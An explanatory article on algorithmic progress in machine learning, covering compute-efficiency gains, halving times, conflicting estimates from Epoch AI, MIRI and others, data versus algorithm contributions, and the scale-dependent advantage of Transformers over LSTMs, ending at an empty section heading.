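# Can algorithmic progress in machine learning speed up, and would that change how much computation AI needs?

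## What is algorithmic progress, and why do AI forecasts depend on it?

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the yearly fall in the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability. It happens as developers find better network designs, training procedures and data. Most estimates put the fall at several-fold a year. People who forecast AI from trends in computing power therefore have to predict how it will continue, and the simplest assumption is a constant rate. That assumption could fail if progress speeds up as more researchers and AI tools work on it, or if progress also changes how much ability a model gains from each extra unit of computation.

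The name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because the usual figures also include gains from better data, which may account for much of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, prefers "software progress" for this reason. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate of progress from more than 200 language-model evaluations, but could not separate the effect of cleaner training text from that of algorithms that make better use of the same text.

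### Training compute and scaling laws

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. A cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOP per second needs about eleven and a half days to perform 10^24 FLOP.

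The total for a language model is easy to approximate. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues counted roughly 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Producing a prediction takes two of the six, and working out how to correct it takes the other four. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

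A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error or ability changes with compute, model size and data. The error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer divides the compute well. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. The relation is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

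Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the formula after training more than 400 models. In their version

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is a floor, the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the penalty for too small a model and the third the penalty for too little data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the budget to enlarge the model 5.5 times and the data only 1.8 times. The new fit called for equal growth in both.

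*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since experiments in different ranges can give different slopes. A scaling regime is a range of conditions in which one law holds.

### The compute-efficiency gain

Suppose last year's method reached a certain loss with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and a new method reaches the same loss with 10^24. The new method needs a third of the FLOP, so its compute-efficiency gain is 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain more generally as the number f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. This definition lets the gain differ between small and large runs, although many estimates treat it as one number.

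A developer can use the gain to reach the old loss with a third of the computation, or keep the same computation budget and train a better model. Under the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a threefold gain at a constant budget lowers the loss by only about 5%. Without the new method, the same reduction would take three times the computation.

Hoffmann and colleagues provided a real example by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, was trained on more than four times as much text, and beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Under their fitted formula, a run that balanced size and data well would reach the same loss as Gopher with about a quarter of the compute. Ho and colleagues calculated that this rebalancing reduces the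 compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of frontier models.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, should be treated separately from other gains. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. This saves compute for anyone who wants a model of that level. But someone must first train the teacher, so distillation does little for a developer trying to reach a level that no model has reached before.

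### Effective compute and halving times

Effective compute is the amount of compute that the methods of some reference year would have needed to match a training run's performance. It equals the run's actual compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency over those methods.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the yearly growth factors of the two multiply. If developers use 3.6 times more compute each year and their methods become 3 times more efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 × 3 = 10.8 in one year and about 117 in two. On a logarithmic scale the contributions add, so each year compute adds 0.56 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and efficiency adds 0.48, for a total of a little over one. For the years from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues multiplied a gain of about 22,000 from algorithms by a millionfold growth in physical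 compute to get 22 billion. They called this picture stylised, and they did not directly observe an efficiency gain of 22,000 anywhere in their dataset.

The gains from separate inventions do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time on small models, the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was a factor of 7.9. A forecaster who estimates a yearly rate by multiplying the published gains for individual techniques will probably overestimate it.

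Researchers often quote the rate as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. A yearly factor g corresponds to a halving time of h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so g = 2^(12/h). The 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models corresponds to a factor of 2.83 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe the same progress as growth in effective compute, which doubles every 12 months if developers need half as much compute each year for the same performance.

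| Yearly factor | Halving time | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 months | 17 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3 years |

The last column assumes that the rate holds for the whole period, which is the very assumption in dispute.

### Measuring ability

Loss is convenient for experiments, but forecasters care about what a model can do, and a single test stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one ability number to each model and one difficulty number to each test, so that a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version of this measure. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude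 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take, a unit that people understand. The time horizon and the ECI move together fairly closely. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

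### How a compute-based forecast works

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster first estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a given AI system with the methods of a reference year. She then projects how much effective compute the best-funded developer will be able to afford in each later year. The forecast date is the year when that projection reaches the estimated requirement. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report. For the second step, according to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra projected algorithmic progress, the price of computation and developers' willingness to spend.

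To see how sensitive a forecast is to its inputs, suppose the requirement is 10^30 FLOP and the largest current training run uses 10^26, a gap of four orders of magnitude.

- With effective compute growing 10.8 times a year, the lines cross after 3.9 years.
- Without any algorithmic progress, compute growth of 3.6 times a year needs 7.2 years.
- If efficiency improves 6 times a year instead of 3, the wait falls to 3 years.
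- If compute stops growing and efficiency keeps improving 3 times a year, it takes 8.4 years.

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about a year at the first of these speeds, and by about two years if only algorithmic progress closes the gap. A forecaster can treat algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute or as a fall in the requirement, but including it in both counts it twice.

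Forecasters use compute as the yardstick because it has a standard unit, scaling laws make its returns fairly regular, and, as Epoch AI points out, many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old before researchers had the compute to make them competitive. Compute may not be the bottleneck, though. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of Cotra's method, Karnofsky acknowledges that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the right task, which could be prohibitively difficult. Still, he thinks the method is more likely to give a date that is too late than one that is too early, partly because AI systems well short of the target might earn a lot of money and help researchers make computation cheaper and more efficient. That would bring the crossing point forward.

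This last possibility bears most directly on the algorithmic term. More physical compute requires money, chips, buildings and electricity, whereas a developer can apply a better training method to machines it already owns. If the supply of research labour suddenly grew, because laboratories hired more people or AI systems took over part of the work, algorithmic efficiency could therefore improve before any new factory opened. Algorithmic progress still depends partly on hardware, because researchers have to test their ideas, sometimes in large runs, and the compute available for these experiments may limit how much extra labour can achieve.

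### Three meanings of "acceleration"

People who argue about whether algorithmic progress will accelerate may have quite different claims in mind.

In the weakest form of speed-up, the yearly rate of progress rises for a while. A halving time might drop from eight months to four because laboratories double their research staff or give them better tools, and then stay there or drift back. The forecast line is then steeper for some years, and the crossing comes earlier by an amount that can be calculated from the size and length of the rise.

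Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. It means that progress keeps speeding up even with human labour and computing hardware held fixed, because better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Whether this happens depends on the returns to research. In Epoch AI's account, the returns are 1 if doubling cumulative research effort doubles compute efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and its monthly effort grows in proportion to efficiency. With returns of 2, each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.4 times as much effort as the one before, but AI supplies that effort twice as fast, so the doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the one before and twice as long, so progress slows down. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1,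 provided that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, holds it back.

Algorithmic progress can also change the scaling law itself, which is different from speeding up. On a graph of ability against the logarithm of compute, an ordinary efficiency gain shifts the whole line sideways, which cuts the compute every run needs by the same factor. A change of regime alters the slope or shape of the line. In experiments on small models, Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference between the LSTM, an older network design, and the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, which imply that halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a Transformer. When the slope changes like this, no single efficiency gain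 describes the improvement, and a compute requirement extrapolated along the old slope will be wrong even if the forecaster has the yearly rate of progress right.

None of these claims implies the others. Hiring can raise the rate of progress for a few years even if the returns to research are well below 1, and one discovery can steepen the scaling law in a decade of otherwise steady improvement. The historical record is also little help in distinguishing a sideways shift from a change of slope. Ho and colleagues fitted a main model in which efficiency improves at a constant rate, but the versions they fitted with scaling exponents that change over time predicted the held-out results almost as well.

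## How fast has the computation needed to train an AI model fallen?

Central estimates of how much the computation needed to train an AI model falls each year range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, with most between 2-fold and 20-fold. Some of this spread is noise, and some arises because researchers measured different things, over different periods, using two different methods.

One way to measure the decline is to pick a score and find each model that matched it with less training compute than any model before it. The slope of compute plotted against release date then gives the rate. This method requires few assumptions, but few models score close to any particular value, so one unusual model can change the result substantially. The other way is to take a large set of models and fit a formula that gives ability as a function of compute and date. This uses much more of the data, but the accuracy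 of the estimate depends on the formula.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown made the best-known early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They trained open-source versions of later networks from scratch and counted the FLOP each used to reach that accuracy.

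GoogLeNet matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, with 4.3 times less training compute. The first version of ShuffleNet did so with 21 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, with 44 times less. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

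Small choices in the experiment substantially affected the measured gains. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts during training, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, although final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

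The rate also varied between tasks. The compute needed to match the higher accuracy of a later network, ResNet-50, halved every 17 months, very close to the AlexNet result. In machine translation, the compute needed halved about every six months, with the Transformer matching a system from three years earlier using 61 times less compute.

Hernandez and Brown thought their main figure, a 44-fold reduction, was probably too low, because their method measures progress only after some system has reached the target performance. AlexNet was the first to reach it. Matching AlexNet by scaling up older methods might have taken vastly more compute, but nobody ran that experiment, so the figure leaves out the gain that made AlexNet possible.

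*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) also used ImageNet, but with a statistical model of more than a hundred image classifiers. It found that better algorithms contributed the equivalent of doubling compute every 9 months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. The two methods gave noticeably different rates even on the same test.

### Language models up to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models in their 2024 paper. They compared about 230 models, published between 2012 and 2023, by how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They began with the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years went by:

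N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is a model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. A model with a billion parameters in 2022 performs like a larger model from 2015. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, better methods increase effective compute at a yearly rate of a + b.

The team tested around 90 versions of this model, checking how well each predicted results it had not seen. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to the computation needed falling by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A halving every 1.5 months would be a 256-fold fall each year, so ruling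 out extremely fast progress depends largely on which version of the model is used.

Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the data which one led to better predictions. The study also covers only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers apply afterwards.

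### Estimates from benchmarks, 2023 to 2025

In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues replaced text prediction with the combined ability score behind the ECI, which they fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They related ability C to training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

where k is the amount of ability that extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

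The estimate of k relies on families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so that differences in ability came from compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's LLaMA. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. These values imply that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

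Because k is in an exponent, modest errors in it greatly change the estimate of how fast the computation needed has fallen. The estimate is 4-fold a year based on LLaMA 2 alone and 20-fold based on LLaMA 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

They then tried other ways of getting the number:

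- Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because models with more compute also tended to have better methods, and the fit credits compute with some of the gain.
- An ordinary regression of ability on compute and release date gave 20-fold.
- Fixing narrow bands of ability, and tracking the cheapest model in each, gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10.

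The fixed-score method can be badly wrong over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If compute needs fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. That rate is implausible, and xAI had probably used more compute than the best available methods needed.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used the fixed-score method and gave the highest of the main estimates. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. The post combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index, the company Artificial Analysis's composite of tests. For each of several ability levels, the author drew a line through the models from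 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model.

The median slope was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement was 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60-fold. These two figures differ fourfold only because they average the same set of lines differently. The author expected a rate of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

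Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed these estimates in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. His best guess was that the compute needed for all training, including post-training, falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought several-fold progress likely because different approaches all supported it. He also made a simpler check using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Comparing that improvement with what earlier GPT models gained from added compute suggests a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year.

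### Why the estimates disagree

The MIRI estimate is so high partly because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods available to a developer trying to reach a new level of ability. Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a follower matches it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, partly by training on the leader's outputs. Catch-up progress was 20-fold, but the leader's own methods may have improved only threefold, because it cannot copy from a model that does not exist yet. Forecasting when someone will first build a given system requires the frontier rate, while the catch-up rate matters more for how soon many others could build one.

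Distillation does not seem to explain the whole gap. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models back into their 2025 dataset, the estimate fell from 6-fold to 5-fold. But developers rarely say which models they distilled, and some frontier models assumed not to be distilled may have learned partly from larger ones. Ho and colleagues mention OpenAI's o3 as a possible example.

Missing information about post-training could bias an estimate in either direction. Studies that cover only pre-training miss the gains from post-training. According to Ho's review for Epoch AI, early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some maths and science tests. But if researchers score a model after such training and count only its pre-training compute, they mistake the effect of the extra compute for better methods.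 Public data on post-training compute is too sparse to correct for this.

Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer. Commenters on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post debated whether this makes comparisons with older models unfair. The gain is real, but part of it may come from this extra computation, which none of these estimates count as training compute.

Even pre-training compute is often secret. Outsiders have to infer it from a model's size, its hardware or the length of the training run, and many of the most capable models are missing from the data because too little is known about them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI laboratories among the biggest unknowns that the companies could help resolve. The laboratories could presumably measure it far better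 than outsiders.

Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, raised a more technical objection to the 2024 study. Its formula assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that every laboratory in a given year has equally good algorithms and data. If the laboratories with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute. It will then overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If small laboratories have the better methods, it will overestimate algorithmic progress instead. According to Ho in the Epoch AI review, Whitfill argued that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the published estimate. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

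Finally, developers may tune their models to benchmarks. If scores rise faster than real ability, the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with ones they do not. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a small difference compared with the 0.55 units the frontier gains in a year, and not a statistically significant one. This is mildly reassuring, but the test would miss tuning that helps with benchmark-style questions in general but not with practical work.

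### How much of the gain comes from better data?

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes in algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so the guess implies that the later model is about a million times more efficient. Yet Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that the two models' algorithms do not look that different. DeepSeek-V3 routes each token through a few specialised parts of its network and handles attention and word order differently, but it is hard to see how changes like these add up to a factor of a million.

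Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In his experience, few purely algorithmic changes in recent years have had a massive effect. The main exceptions he names are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training, and he notes that both depend heavily on their datasets. He considers improvements to optimisers and network layers minor by comparison.

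Part of the case is that developers now put much more work into data. They used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they carefully filter and mix text and add synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written or rewritten. Ho's review adds some evidence from spending, reporting that Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025.

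Synthetic data and distillation can produce very large measured gains, partly because of how researchers count compute. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a large "teacher" model and another 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on its outputs. Researchers usually count only the 10^24 FLOP, leaving out the compute used to train the teacher and generate the text. If the small model matches an older one that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the measured gain is 30-fold. But training both models took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the actual reduction is less than threefold. If many small models share one teacher, the actual reduction per model gets closer to the measured one.

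Ho accepts that data explains much of the progress, but doubts that distillation and synthetic data explain the full rate, because several studies tried to exclude models trained with them and still found rapid gains. Some algorithmic gains may also grow with the size of the training run, so the same few inventions would look like faster progress as runs get larger. Ho thinks better data is the more natural explanation for the latest gains, since models kept improving while training compute grew little.

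An experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to directly separate the effects of training recipes and training data. The team took a public recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, such as a 2025 recipe with 2019 text or the reverse. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

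At 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge's claim for public methods at this scale. However, changing the recipe and data together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year. That is a factor of about 15 over the six years, compared with 44 if the two separate factors are multiplied.

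Neither result transfers easily to commercial models. The largest training run in the experiment used about one sixty-thousandth of the computation that Chinchilla took. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many inventions in model design also matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable or make them affordable, and those benefits would not show up in an experiment with small models. But the experiment could also understate what data has contributed, because its text collections were mostly different selections from the same crawl of the web. It did not test synthetic text, material written by experts or the tasks that laboratories build for reinforcement learning.

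Whether these gains can continue depends partly on their source. Developers can filter a fixed stock of web text only so many times, and progress from better data would slow if synthetic data turned out to be a poor substitute for new text. But testing different mixtures of data is a routine kind of experiment that AI systems might take over early, a point the team credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

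### Has the rate increased?

The best-known estimates of how fast the computation needed to train an AI model has fallen rose from 1.7-fold a year in 2020 to about 3-fold in 2024, 6-fold in late 2025, and 16- to 60-fold a few weeks later. This rise may not mean that progress sped up. The two papers from late 2025 cover almost the same years, so the rate of progress cannot have tripled between them.

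| Source | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly factor | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 2019–2025 | Score on ten easy tests | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's loss | 2.5 | none |
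| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Intelligence Index score | 16 or 60 | 2–200, around a forecast of 20 |

Cunningham and colleagues state that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages 2.5-fold a year, or a halving about every nine months, which is almost the same as the rate for 2012 to 2023. This is the one recent figure based on error in predicting text, as in the 2024 study, and it shows no increase in the rate of progress. But GPT-2's loss is now very easy to reach, and progress on it could easily fail to reflect any changes since then in reasoning and coding.

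Other recent figures are also close to the old ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time from the 2024 study with a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3-fold a year based on the falling price of open models. The three figures don't measure the same thing, and Amodei's is only a guess, though he has access to information that outside researchers lack.

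Detecting an acceleration properly requires applying one method to one task over two periods. Ho and colleagues came closest to this in 2024. They let the rate of progress in their model change once, at the start of a chosen year, and repeated the test for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the change in every test, but the difference was pronounced only when the chosen year was 2017. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that they had too little data to detect a smaller one.

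The Transformer also appeared in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated that it improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would (interval 3.3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture. If that is right, a rate measured over two or three years depends heavily on whether that period includes such a change, and faster progress after a major invention doesn't necessarily mean that the long-run rate has risen.

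Faster growth in benchmark scores since 2024 does not settle the question either, because scores also depend on how much compute developers use to train models and to answer questions. Reasoning models quite plausibly did speed up algorithmic progress, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the growth of post-training. But estimates for 2023 to 2025 range from 2.7-fold to 60-fold depending on the method, and the low end is the same as the 2024 study's figure for 2012 to 2023. The published estimates therefore cannot show whether the rate has increased or stayed constant.

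Forecasters face large uncertainty about the current rate, even before considering whether it will accelerate. The developer in the earlier example is four orders of magnitude short of a compute requirement, and their physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. They would need 4.7 years to reach the requirement at the lower end of Ho's interval (2-fold a year), 2.6 years at his best guess (10-fold), and 1.8 years at 50-fold. The higher rates rely on evidence from developers catching up with existing models, so they should probably get less weight in a forecast of the first system to reach a new level.

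## Do better algorithms help equally at every scale of training?

The best experimental evidence shows that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the size of the training run. This contradicts the assumption behind most published rates of algorithmic progress, that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs. If other important inventions behave like the Transformer, much of the measured progress came from larger training budgets, and progress would slow if those budgets stopped growing.

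### A shift and a change of slope

Suppose an old method's loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. New method A needs a third of the old method's compute to reach any given loss, a threefold gain at every scale. New method B equals the old method at 10^20 FLOP, but its exponent is −0.06, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To match B's loss, the old method needs compute proportional to B's compute to the power 0.06/0.05, or 1.2. B's compute-efficiency gain therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.2.

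| FLOP used by the new method | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 10^20 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10^24 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 16 |

Researchers who compared the two at 10^20 FLOP would choose A, although B is better in any run above about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. B can also give the false impression that people keep inventing better methods, because if developers use four times more compute each year, the gain from B rises by about a third annually even if nobody improves it.

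### The Transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations. In an ablation, a researcher takes a modern model, swaps one component for its older equivalent, and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and found small gains:

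- Normalising the numbers inside the network before each attention step, instead of after it, gave a gain of 1.87.
- AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting a model's parameters, gave a gain of 1.67 over SGD, an older and simpler rule.
- Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order, gave 1.44.
- SwiGLU, a newer choice of the non-linear function inside each layer, gave 1.17.
- Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, gave less than 1.05.

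Multiplying these figures would again overstate the combined effect. The team built a "Retro" Transformer by undoing four of the changes at once (all but the optimiser). The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times more efficient than the Retro one. The team compares undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

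Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale. The team estimated that inventions it had not tested would add less than another factor of 10, which would keep the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

They therefore trained both designs on the same collection of web text at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. For each design they took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067.

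The gain from switching to a modern Transformer rose from a factor of 7.9 at about 10^15 FLOP to 29 at a lower loss, which the Transformer reached with roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP. This agrees with the exponents. Their ratio, 0.093/0.067, is about 1.39, so the gain should grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold per tenfold increase. By the same calculation, the gap between the Retro and modern Transformers grows only about 11% per tenfold increase, so the team treated it as constant. SGD and AdamW also had nearly the same slope as each other.

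The team then extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the largest training runs of 2023. The total gain over an LSTM comes to 3,360, which is roughly the product of three parts:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, where the parts add up to the total, the first two changes account for nearly 90% of it. The paper's first version reported gains of 6.3 and 26 for the small runs and 21,400 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, its assumed frontier for 2025. Several commentaries use those older numbers.

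The revised total is about a sixth of the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small inventions could account for the rest.

### Chinchilla rebalancing

Chinchilla rebalancing is the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the increase for a larger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing model size and text roughly equally. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of the Kaplan rule, parameters grow as compute to the power 0.73 and tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Under the Chinchilla rule, the powers are about 0.45 and 0.55.

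The two rules give nearly the same results for small budgets but differ more as budgets grow. The table shows both rules at three budgets, with the gain calculated using the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.27 billion parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.23 billion parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.0 |
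| 10^21 | 8 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7 |

The older advice was wrong largely because it was based on small models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies also traced the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and to their use of a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training. The error made little difference at the model sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested.

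This part of the 3,360 is calculated with the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, so it is only as accurate as that formula. Developers can also make this gain only once. A developer who already divides the budget well gets nothing more from rebalancing, however large the next run is, although the gain measured against the old rule keeps growing.

### Progress relative to what?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from this that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep using the same modern design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts (in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network), but train it with more compute each year. Their methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, assuming that mixture of experts always doubles efficiency.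 A forecaster using an old baseline could therefore observe fast progress for years while no laboratory improved its methods.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, instead holds the scale fixed, using figures from the first version of the paper above. From 2017 to 2025, the efficiency gain is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did, but 155-fold if every run stays at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so a team that already used Transformers would have seen much slower progress at that scale.

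### How far does the result extend?

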